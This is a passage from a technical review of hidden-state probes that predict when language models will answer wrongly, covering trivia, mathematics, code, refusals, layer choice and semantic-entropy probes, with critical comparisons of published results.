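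Kadavath and colleagues used Anthropic's own models and released no code. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested a simpler estimator, the difference-of-means probe, on six models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B. The probe measures how far the hidden state at the end of the question lies along the direction from the average state for questions answered wrongly to the average for those answered correctly. The models answered at temperature 0, and the questions were open-ended to make lucky guesses rare.

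They set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose the layer, testing every second layer in the small models and every fourth in the large ones. Early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle. The best layer was 14 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and 76 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained the probe on other TriviaQA questions and tested it on five datasets not used for training or for choosing the layer. These covered the countries that cities are in, the birth years of notable people, the winners of Olympic gold medals, sums, and GSM8K problems.

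The main baseline was an external predictor, a logistic regression trained to predict which TriviaQA questions each language model would answer correctly. Its input was the text of the question, converted into 3,072 numbers by an OpenAI embedding model. The other baseline was the confidence each language model stated, as a percentage, when asked. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

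| Test set | Hidden-state probe | Question embedding | Stated confidence | Models where the probe beat the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held out) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1 of 6 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 6 of 6 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 6 of 6 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 5 of 6 |
| Arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 6 of 6 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 2 of 6 |

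On new trivia questions, the embedding did slightly better than the probe, except with the 70B model. Boosted decision trees, a more flexible external predictor, did better still, with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.90, and beat the probe for all six models. So on familiar kinds of questions, an observer without access to the model's internals could predict its mistakes at least as well as this simple probe.

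The order reversed on new kinds of factual questions, where the boosted trees fell below even the logistic regression on all three sets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the embedding predictors had learned patterns specific to TriviaQA, while the probe had found a signal of the model's own competence. The results support the first claim more firmly than the second. They show that a probe trained on trivia transfers better than an embedding predictor trained on trivia, but an embedding predictor might do well on questions about cities if it were trained on them.

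Some results for individual models differ from the averages. For Qwen on medals, the embedding scored 0.622 and the probe 0.586. For Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, asking the model for a confidence score gave 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

The choice of training set also mattered. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate direction on each dataset and found that those from the small, specialized sets were mostly at right angles to one another, so a state's score on one did little to predict its score on another. The exceptions were cities and birth years, whose directions were also closer to the one from TriviaQA. Some of these directions probably picked up features that happened to correlate with correct answers in a single dataset. The TriviaQA direction generally transferred best, likely because TriviaQA's questions are so varied. Llama 3.3 70B showed good transfer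 between more pairs of datasets than any other model tested.

Extra trivia questions didn't fix the failure on GSM8K, where the probe stayed near chance at every training size.

### Mathematics

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on the last few prompt tokens to predict, before the model answers, whether the majority answer from five samples would be right. Probes trained on GSM8K had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.78 on it, depending on the model. Probes trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, scored between 0.69 and 0.73 on GSM8K for all but one of the models and settings. The exception, a distilled DeepSeek model, scored 0.515.

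Models may well fail at recalling facts and at solving word problems for different reasons, which would explain why a probe trained on trivia missed the errors. The two studies also set different tasks. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' models solved between 11% and 44% of the GSM8K problems, whereas Lugoloobi and colleagues' solved between 76% and 95%. The lower scores suggest that those models wrote out little or no working, so a "wrong" label may reflect different kinds of failure in the two studies.

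The mathematics probes also predict success better than simple features of the question's text. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B on GSM8K, the probe's AUROC was 0.784, compared with 0.568 for a classifier based on the words in the question (TF-IDF, which gives rarer words more weight) and 0.59 for question length. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues predicted whether step-by-step reasoning would succeed before the model had written its first token. Their probe did better than a BERT classifier given the reasoning text.

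Probes on the hidden states predict how hard a problem is for people better than how hard it is for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes trained on these ratings predicted them with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 means the same order. The correlation for the models' own success rates was only 0.40 to 0.64. Even so, a probe trained on a model's results predicted that model's failures better than the human ratings did, so it had learned something beyond what students find hard.

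Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that the signal weakens when a model reasons for longer. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, the average AUROC on three mathematics sets fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. Most of this fall comes from AIME 2025, a competition set with only 30 problems. At high effort the model got 28 of them right, so the AUROC on AIME depends on how the probe ranked the two wrong answers. On MATH, with 5,000 test problems, the AUROC was 0.848 at low effort and 0.855 at high effort. The American competition problems provide better evidence of a decline, as the AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691 over nearly 3,000 test questions. GSM8K shows a similar drop.

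### Code

Programming tasks offer a cleaner test because unit tests determine whether each answer is correct. In *Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench to Qwen3 4B. He trained a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the model's first program would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.955, averaged over 50 random splits of the tasks. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training part of each split.

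Harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions, so the probe could have been measuring length. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.720, and more flexible models fitted to length did no better. To remove the effect of length from the hidden states, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the state's 2,560 numbers from prompt length, then kept only the difference between the number and the line. A probe trained on these differences still scored 0.940.

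The exact figures are uncertain, partly because they changed between versions of the paper. The earlier version, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, reported 0.881 for the probe. The difference between the two versions is far larger than the reported margin of ±0.006, which covers only the variation between random splits of the same 444 tasks. The paper's counts also imply that only 62 first attempts passed. At least 136 of the 382 failures hit a limit of 768 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted which tasks would make the model reach that limit.

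Length is also a weak baseline for code. On LiveCodeBench, Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether at least one of five programs from Qwen2.5-Coder 3B would pass. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.91, and the word-based classifier reached 0.86 without access to the model. Much of the predictive information in the hidden states could therefore be available from the task descriptions.

Di Cicco also examined second attempts, for which the prompt included the failed program and its error message. The final hidden state shifted between the first prompt and the second, and the average direction of this shift was different before successful repairs than before failed ones. The direction of this difference was similar in two random halves of the 246 cases, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with about zero when the outcomes were shuffled.

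### Refusals and wrong answers

These estimators partly predict whether the model will attempt an answer at all. Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested answered "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed for an answer, and the researchers labelled this as wrong. The questions that got this response scored lowest on the TriviaQA direction, below those the model attempted but got wrong. The highest-scoring questions included ones where the model gave the correct birth years for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, along with some near misses, such as 1892 instead of 1882 for A. A. Milne. The researchers suggest that the direction could be read as a measure of confidence.

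Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, separated refusals from wrong answers. The test had 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. Kazei compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that used only information about the question, such as its words, length, subject and expected difficulty.

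For Qwen3 1.7B, the hidden state added only 2.4 percentage points of accuracy in predicting correct answers, which was within the variation between test splits. On the obscure questions, the probe did worse than the best text classifier. The hidden state helped more in predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, adding 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. A probe that counts refusals as errors can therefore score well but still be poor at detecting confident mistakes.

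In Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, the hidden state added 21 to 25 points in predicting correctness on balanced samples from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame. About 83% of the gain remained when Kazei left refusals out of the evaluation. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the gains for Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B were within two points of each other. Kazei's possible explanation is a stage in Llama 3's training that taught the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. This could have made the signal in the hidden state easier to find, but a comparison of three model families can't establish the cause. Qwen3 1.7B graded all the models' answers, so the labels may also contain errors.

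Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, similarly found that what a model will do is easier to predict than whether it will be right. Using the last prompt token, their probes on Llama 3.1 8B could often predict which option the model would choose after writing out its reasoning. They could also predict refusals. When Ashok and May kept only predictions above a confidence threshold, over 90% were correct. These covered 15% of the prompts in one dataset and 83% in another. But probes trained to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong had near-random accuracy. Lucky guesses may partly explain this, and the result may not carry over to open questions.

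### Choosing a model before it answers

Even an imperfect estimate can be useful if it saves an expensive answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models or reasoning settings and sent each question to the one with the highest value of

estimated chance of success − λ × cost

Here cost is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much weight a saving gets. Each candidate must process the prompt once, which takes little compute compared with writing a long solution.

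On MATH, always using gpt-oss-20b at high effort gave 92.0% accuracy for $40.00. Using the probes to choose a model gave 92.1% for $12.56, a saving of about 70%. Much of that saving didn't require probes, because always using gpt-oss-20b at medium effort gave 91.4% for $11.78. Choosing with perfect knowledge of which models would succeed would have given 95.7% for about $6.40.

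## Which layer and which token carry the signal

An estimator that runs after the model answers has far more hidden states available than one that uses only the question. The choice of hidden state often affects the estimator's score more than the type of probe does.

In an example from Orgad and colleagues, a model answers "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Hidden states reflect only the text so far, so those at "The capital of Connecticut" can't depend on "Hartford". The state at the last token can depend on the whole sentence, but it may not retain whether "Hartford" was right, because the model uses it to help predict the next token. That prediction dominates the last few layers, whose output the model converts into probabilities for the next token. A probe needs a token late enough to include the answer and a layer deep enough to have processed it, but a token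 too late or a layer too deep can weaken the signal.

### The signal along a response

Orgad and colleagues looked for where the signal is strongest in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their ten datasets covered trivia, film roles, questions with and without a source passage, two pronoun tests, logical inference, arithmetic and film reviews. The models wrote answers of any length at temperature 0. Most datasets had 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing.

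In one study, researchers trained a separate logistic regression for each layer at each token position, from the end of the question to the end of the response. They then used validation data to choose a layer for each position. Middle to later layers usually worked best.

In nearly all the models and datasets, the signal was strong at the end of the question, weakened as the response went on, and peaked at the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford", where a change would alter whether the answer is correct. It then dropped and partly recovered at the end of the response. The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models.

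| Token | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, Math | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Second-to-last token of response | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Last token of response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The hidden state at the last exact answer token predicted correctness better than the one at the last token of the response in 38 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and better than the one at the end of the question in 39. The gain varied a lot. On TriviaQA, it was 0.14 over the last token of the response for Mistral and only 0.02 for Llama. The end of the question did better only for the base Mistral model on logical inference, with 0.88 against 0.84.

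When the prompt included a source passage, probes at the exact answer tokens scored much higher than probes at the end of the question. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, scores rose from between 0.53 and 0.63 at the end of the question to between 0.74 and 0.77 at the exact answer tokens. At temperature 0 the prompt already determines the answer, so random sampling can't explain this gain. The model's computation after the question must have made information about correctness easier for a linear probe to use.

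Simpler methods also benefit from using the exact answer tokens. On TriviaQA, the probability of the least likely exact answer token scored 0.85 for the Mistral base model, compared with 0.84 for the probe. Both methods scored 0.82 for the Llama base model.

### Finding the answer tokens

To probe the hidden state at the exact answer, such as "Hartford", researchers must first locate that answer in the response. Orgad and colleagues used simple rules when a task had a fixed set of possible answers. For open questions, they first searched the response for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they asked Mistral 7B Instruct to copy out the short answer, making up to five attempts to get text that appeared in the response. If every attempt failed, they dropped the question so that the probe couldn't treat a missing answer as a sign of error.

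This procedure locates most of the right answers by string matching and most of the wrong ones with a language model. If the language model tends to include an extra word, the probe could learn to detect that pattern. Orgad and colleagues don't report a test for this. Using the same extraction method for every response would remove the risk.

A deployed system has no reference answer, so it would need a model to extract every answer. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA responses, each of the four models successfully extracted the answer from 95% to 99% of its own responses, so the main drawback is the extra model call per response, which removes some of a probe's speed advantage.

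Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, suggest using the last token of the response's first sentence, which takes less compute. This improved the average AUROC of every detector they tested. It helped most with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which often kept writing until it reached the 30-token answer limit. The gain was smaller for Mistral 7B Instruct, which usually stopped after one sentence.

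The rule can also pick the wrong answer. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the Llama model first answered "No", then reasoned further and ended with "yes". If the grader marks the final "yes", a probe on the first sentence assesses the earlier "No" instead.

A biography or a summary has no single short answer. Orgad and colleagues suggest probing the most meaningful names and facts in such texts, but they don't test this. Obeso and colleagues label individual names, dates and citations, so a probe can score each one separately.

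### Choosing a layer

Detection usually improves from the early layers to the middle or later layers, then levels off or declines. The best layer depends on the model and the data. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports best layers ranging from 9% of the way through GPT-2 Small to 85% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports the best results for the same Qwen model at layer 18 of 28, or 64% of the way through, on different data.

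The best layer depends on the task, even within one family of models. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. For hidden states read after the answer, the median best layer was 68% of the way through the model for trivia and 89% for medicine. The best layer was more consistent across model sizes when counted from the output, with a median of 9 layers from the end for the 0.6B model, 11 for the 8B model and 7 for the 32B model.

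Picking the layer with the highest test score exaggerates the result, because one of many noisy scores will be high by luck. Chiu and Liu measured this effect in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) by shuffling the correctness labels. The best probe across all layers and four regions of the response still scored between 0.53 and 0.58, although there was nothing to learn. With the real labels, they also used nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer using only the training part of each split. This lowered the AUROC by 0.01 on average and by 0.07 at most.

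Wang and colleagues tried to choose a layer without correctness labels. Their method estimates the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states at each layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. For each state, they find the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors among the other answers. If the states have dimension d, then

average of ln(r₂ / r₁) = 1 / d

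In many dimensions, the two neighbors are almost equally far away, so the logarithm is small and d is large. The estimated dimension often peaks in the middle layers and again near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects meaning and the second a return to surface wording as the model prepares the next token. Their method picks the first peak that isn't soon followed by a higher dimension.

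On question answering, the new method hardly beat choosing the layer whose probe had the lowest validation loss. Average AUROC was 0.725 for both methods with Llama, and 0.853 against 0.846 with Mistral. The gain was larger on summaries, at 0.608 against 0.591 for Llama and 0.771 against 0.712 for Mistral. The new method took about 10 seconds instead of about 30, which saves little time for anyone who already has labels to train the probe.

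A poor choice of layer sometimes makes little difference. Lee and colleagues' probes on 7B and 8B models had an average AUROC of 0.918 at the last layer, 0.941 at the middle one and 0.952 at the best one. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) replaced layers chosen by a published rule with randomly chosen ones. For one probe, PR-AUC rose from 0.330 to 0.380, though AUROC fell. This was a single random draw, so it shows only that such rules need checking against a simple alternative.

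### Combining layers and tokens

An estimator can also combine several layers instead of relying on one. Lee and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the five layers that did best in cross-validation on the training data, then averaged their predictions. This gave an AUROC of 0.954, barely above the 0.952 of the best single layer, but without requiring that layer to be identified in advance. Averaging all the layers gave 0.944, and a network that learned how to weight them gave 0.928.

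Kirin instead joined the hidden states from three layers into one long vector and averaged them over the tokens. With a linear probe, averaging hidden states gives the same result as averaging the scores of the separate tokens before the sigmoid:

w·(average of h) + b = average of (w·h + b)

Whether averaging over an answer's tokens helps depends on how many of them carry the signal. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, each with independent noise of the same size. If every token carries the same signal, averaging leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise by √20, or about 4.5. If only one token carries it, averaging divides the signal by 20 and the noise by 4.5, so the signal becomes 4.5 times weaker relative to the noise. Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that short factual answers are closer to the second case.

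Attention pooling learns which tokens to emphasize. As *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, training fits a query vector q along with the classifier. The query gives token t the weight

αₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

and the probe classifies the weighted average Σ αₜhₜ. The weights add up to 1, so a token with a much higher q·h than the others dominates the average. This could let the probe find "Hartford" without a separate extraction step, if the answer tokens have something in common that q can detect.

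Attention probes can be much more accurate than single-token probes when the position of the relevant token varies. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports 88.0% accuracy for an attention probe on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, compared with 31.9% for a linear probe on single tokens. However, these probes predicted the model's final multiple-choice answer, not whether it would be correct. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) also found that learned attention over the prompt tokens beat linear probing at predicting errors before generation.

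A probe can apply attention across layers as well as across tokens. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) compared the two using probes trained on TriviaQA. Attention across layers did much better on questions about cities but slightly worse on further trivia questions.

Max pooling is another way to combine tokens. The network in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* turns each hidden state into a set of features, keeps each feature's highest value across the response, and combines these values with a linear layer. It can therefore use signs of error from several tokens, such as a name and a date, whereas a method that gives each token a single score and keeps only the highest relies on one token.

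### Linear and nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe can detect combinations of features that a weighted sum misses, but it may also fit more noise. Lee and colleagues compared logistic regression with a neural network of 256 units on three models and three datasets. At the best layer, the two probes' AUROCs differed by at most 0.002 in all nine model-dataset pairs.

Strengthening the penalty on large weights mattered more, raising the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.935 to 0.957 in a separate comparison on instruction-tuned models. On the base models, the difference-of-means direction averaged only 0.834, while logistic regression reached 0.952. Logistic regression can adjust its weights for correlations between the numbers in a hidden state, which the difference-of-means direction ignores.

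These results come from matched pairs of prewritten texts and may not carry over to a model's own answers. In a pilot with 817 TruthfulQA examples, Lee and colleagues applied the difference-of-means direction from the paired texts to answers the model had generated. The direction's AUROC was 0.477, about chance.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, found that nonlinear probes were better than linear ones at detecting individual fabricated tokens in generated text. Their AUROC and accuracy columns are identical, so at least one is probably wrong. The table therefore shows instead the share of fabricated tokens each probe caught at a 10% false-alarm rate.

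| Test set | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual responses | 0.689 | 0.702 |
| Long factual responses, extended set | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| Medical answers | 0.735 | 0.770 |
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.689 |

The first three gains are small. The fourth is very large, mainly because the linear probe did badly. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe did well on TriviaQA answers, so a difference in training or in the match between probe and text could explain much of the gap.

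Mrykhin and Malykh kept the probe linear but changed the hidden states it used by inserting a few trainable vectors into the model's input. They trained these vectors together with the probe and left the model's weights unchanged. For Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.856, so the original linear probe had missed much usable information. Training took about 85 GPU minutes, and every response needs another run through the model with the added vectors.

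### Multiple choice: the option before the letter

In a multiple-choice task, a model has to choose an option and then output its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that information about the chosen option and information about its letter appear at different tokens. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B as the models answered four-option school science questions.

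A probe on the middle layers could already identify the winning option at the line break after the last option. At the later tokens, where the prompt says "Answer: (", the winning option was easy to identify only in the late layers.

To separate the option from its letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order. For example, if the correct option was third, its letter might change from C to A. At the line break, the existing probe still identified the third position but not the new letter. Close to the output, a probe could identify the letter A but no longer the position. This suggests that the models first select an option and later attach the letter to it.

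A probe on the answer letter may miss a signal that was clearer when the model finished reading the options. The science questions were easy, so the model usually chose correctly. The experiment therefore shows when the choice becomes available, but gives little evidence on whether a probe could tell a correct choice from an incorrect one.

### Diffusion models: all tokens at once

A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked tokens and fills them in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. Each hidden state can draw on the whole row, so the correctness signal depends less on a token's position in the text and more on how many steps the model has completed.

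Chiu and Liu probed two such models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, at seven points during 128 steps. The table gives the AUROC ranges across the two models for predicting whether the finished output would be correct.

| Task | Before any token is filled in | Best later score |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data (JSON) | 0.78–0.80 | about 0.04 higher |
| School mathematics | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Python functions | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 |
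| Science questions | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 |

The early signal seems to mostly reflect the prompt's difficulty. A probe at the last prompt token of Qwen2.5 7B, a left-to-right model, predicted the diffusion models' successes almost as well, with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.76. Chiu and Liu also started five versions of each JSON output and used the probe after one step to choose which to finish. This didn't improve accuracy, as expected if the probe detects how hard the task is but not whether a particular attempt will succeed.

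The later gains could come partly from visible features of the output. On the science questions, a classifier given only the letter the model chose scored 0.640 for LLaDA and 0.681 for Dream. Probing exact answer tokens carries the same risk in tasks with few possible answers, because the probe can learn which answers the model tends to get wrong. On mathematics, though, the hidden-state probe beat a classifier based on length and formatting by 0.10 for LLaDA and 0.25 for Dream.

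Diffusion models and left-to-right models both seem to build up the signal as they produce an answer. Chiu and Liu describe this build-up as unique to diffusion models, but their comparison used a left-to-right model only at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. Between the end of the question and the answer tokens, Orgad and colleagues' probes of left-to-right models gained at least as much as was gained over the diffusion steps, rising from 0.72 to 0.92 for Mistral on arithmetic.

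## Probes trained to predict semantic entropy

Most of the probes covered so far learn from graded answers, so they need an answer key or a grader. Probes trained to predict semantic entropy need neither. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning, on the theory that they will differ more when the model has not learned the answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the measure in 2023. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues trained probes to predict it from a single hidden state.

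### Computing semantic entropy

Suppose we sample ten answers from a model to the question of which country Hungerford is in. An entailment model, which predicts whether one statement follows from another, then compares the answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each follows from the other, as with "England" and "It's in England". This test can be too strict. "England" follows from "Berkshire, England" but not the other way round, so these two may end up in separate groups even though both give the same country.

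With p as the share of the answers in each group,

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

If six of ten answers are "Ireland", three are "England" and one is "Wales", the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.90 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. The entropy of ten answers ranges from zero, when all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30, when all have different meanings. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the entropy would still be 0.90 if six answers were "England" and three were "Ireland".

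(Kossen and colleagues print the formula for the shares with K, the number of groups, as the divisor. This must be a slip, since the shares here would then be 2, 1 and 1/3. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, correctly divide by N, the number of samples.)

Computing semantic entropy requires a lot of computation, with ten extra answers per question and, if they all differ, 45 comparisons in each direction. The entailment model also makes mistakes. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a missed match splits a group of equivalent answers and inflates the entropy, particularly on the short answers to TriviaQA.

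### Training the probe

For each training question, Kossen and colleagues had the model write one answer greedily (temperature 0) and stored a hidden state from that run. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed the semantic entropy of those ten. The probe learns to predict this entropy from the stored hidden state.

They first turned each entropy score into a label of "high" or "low". The threshold γ is the one that minimizes

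Σ (H − average of low scores)² over the low scores + Σ (H − average of high scores)² over the high scores

where H is a question's entropy. Take five questions with entropies of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 1.6 and 1.8. A threshold between 0.4 and 1.6 gives a total of 0.10, while one between 0.2 and 0.4 gives 1.17, so the procedure picks the wide gap. Cutting the scores into two equal halves worked almost as well.

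A logistic regression then learns to estimate the probability that a question has high entropy. At test time it needs only one hidden state, without sampling or an entailment model.

Kossen and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states at two token positions. One is the last token of the prompt, which gives an estimate before the model writes anything, and the other is the last token of the answer, just before the end-of-text marker. Semantic entropy is a property of the question, so the written answer adds no new information about it, though the extra computation may make it easier to detect. Like any estimator that depends only on the question, even a perfect entropy probe would give every answer to a question the same score, so it could not pick the best one.

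### How well hidden states predict entropy

The experiments used questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD (reading-comprehension questions, given without their passages) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini gave short answers of about 15 characters. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B gave full-sentence answers of about 100 characters.

For short answers, the probes separated high-entropy from low-entropy questions with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, layer and question set. Scores were only slightly lower when the probes read the hidden state before the answer rather than after it. Scores for short answers generally rose towards the last layers, while those for full-sentence answers more often peaked in the middle layers. Kossen and colleagues think this is because the last layers mostly represent the next token, which in a long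 sentence often has more to do with grammar than with uncertainty.

One of the highest scores, for Llama 2 7B on BioASQ, is misleading. The probe did very well even in the earliest layers, where the model has done little processing. BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many yes-or-no questions. Answers that say only yes or no can form at most two groups, so their entropy can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Llama 2 7B often didn't know the answers to the other questions, and its answers to those varied much more. A probe could therefore get a high score by recognizing yes-or-no questions, without detecting any uncertainty.

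To check for such false cues, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. Most of the probe's estimates were around 0.9 without a passage, and they also fell when the passage was added, even though the probe had never trained on prompts with passages.

This is good evidence that the probe detects more than the type of question, because the questions stayed the same. It would be stronger if Kossen and colleagues had reported a control with an irrelevant passage, since adding any passage might lower the estimate. The 26% accuracy is odd, because their appendix gives 64.8% for the same model's short answers on TriviaQA. They don't explain the difference, which could come from a change in the prompt.

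### Detecting errors on familiar and new tasks

A probe that predicts entropy is useful as an error detector only if high entropy goes with wrong answers. Kossen and colleagues compared their entropy probes with accuracy probes, which they trained on graded answers with the same type of classifier and number of examples. On new questions from the training dataset, the two performed about equally well. The average difference ranged from 2.0 AUROC points in favor of the accuracy probe to 2.8 in favor of the entropy probe, depending on the model and answer length.

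The entropy probe did better on unseen tasks. The table gives its average lead, with standard errors.

| Model | Answers | Lead over the accuracy probe (AUROC points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | short | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | short | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | short | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | short | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | full sentence | 6.2 ± 1.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | full sentence | 2.2 ± 0.4 |

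The paper describes the training data for this test in two contradictory ways. According to the main text, each probe was trained on one question set and scored on the others, but a figure caption describes training on every set except the one used for scoring. The appendix confirms that the averages in the table come from probes trained on a single set.

Training on one dataset makes it easy for an accuracy probe to learn that dataset's quirks, so a more varied training set might have reduced the entropy probe's lead.

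The entropy probes did worse than methods that sample ten answers, including semantic entropy itself. Kossen and colleagues suggest closing the gap with more training data, which is easy to collect because the questions need no reference answers. Their short-answer experiments used only about 2,000 examples. The model has to write eleven answers for each new example, but this only has to be done once.

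### Why entropy might be an easier target

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for why entropy probes transfer better than accuracy probes. The first is that semantic entropy depends only on the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world and on a grader that makes mistakes. In support, they show that probes predict entropy more accurately than they predict correctness. The BioASQ result weakens this argument, because entropy can also be easy to predict from the form of the question.

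Their other explanation is that accuracy probes learn features specific to one dataset, such as a subject on which the model does badly.

The grading method may also have contributed to the entropy probe's lead. Kossen and colleagues graded short answers with token F1, a word-overlap score that often marks correct answers wrong when they contain extra words. Only the accuracy probe was trained on these labels. The researchers graded full-sentence answers with GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the entropy probe's lead on Llama 2 70B was 2.2 points, compared with 7.9 for short answers. Answer length also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the grader's effect.

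### Later tests

Two 2026 papers from the University of Oxford, where the original work was also done, compared both kinds of probe on newer models. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven in the same size range. Both used the hidden state at the end of the prompt and graded answers with a language model. The table gives average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers.

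| Question set | Models | Sampled entropy | Entropy probe | Accuracy probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4 | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 4 | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| Medical exam questions | 4 | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |
| TriviaQA | 7 | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 7 | 0.663 | 0.628 | 0.679 |

The accuracy probe did better in four of the five comparisons and was nearly equal in the other. This is less favorable to entropy probes than the original finding that the two were roughly equal on familiar data. Better grading may have helped the accuracy probes, but the models and the token used for the probes also differed. The results for four models are noisy because there were only 150 test questions per dataset.

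Neither paper repeated the comparison on unseen tasks, so the main argument for entropy probes still depends on Kossen and colleagues' experiments. An entropy probe remains the natural choice for someone who has many questions but no reference answers. If reliable labels are available for the task, these results favor an accuracy probe.

Entropy's usefulness as a target also depends on the task. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of sampled semantic entropy averaged 0.625 across eight question-answering datasets, compared with 0.760 for perplexity. On two sets of school mathematics problems, it was 0.509, close to chance, while perplexity scored 0.783. A probe that predicted this entropy perfectly would therefore be almost useless for finding wrong answers to these problems. The low scores may be partly due to using five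 samples instead of ten, and the entailment model may have struggled to group long worked solutions by meaning.

### Errors the model repeats

An entropy probe can estimate entropy correctly and still fail to predict whether an answer is correct. If a model outputs that Hungerford is in Ireland in all ten samples, the entropy is zero but the answer is wrong.

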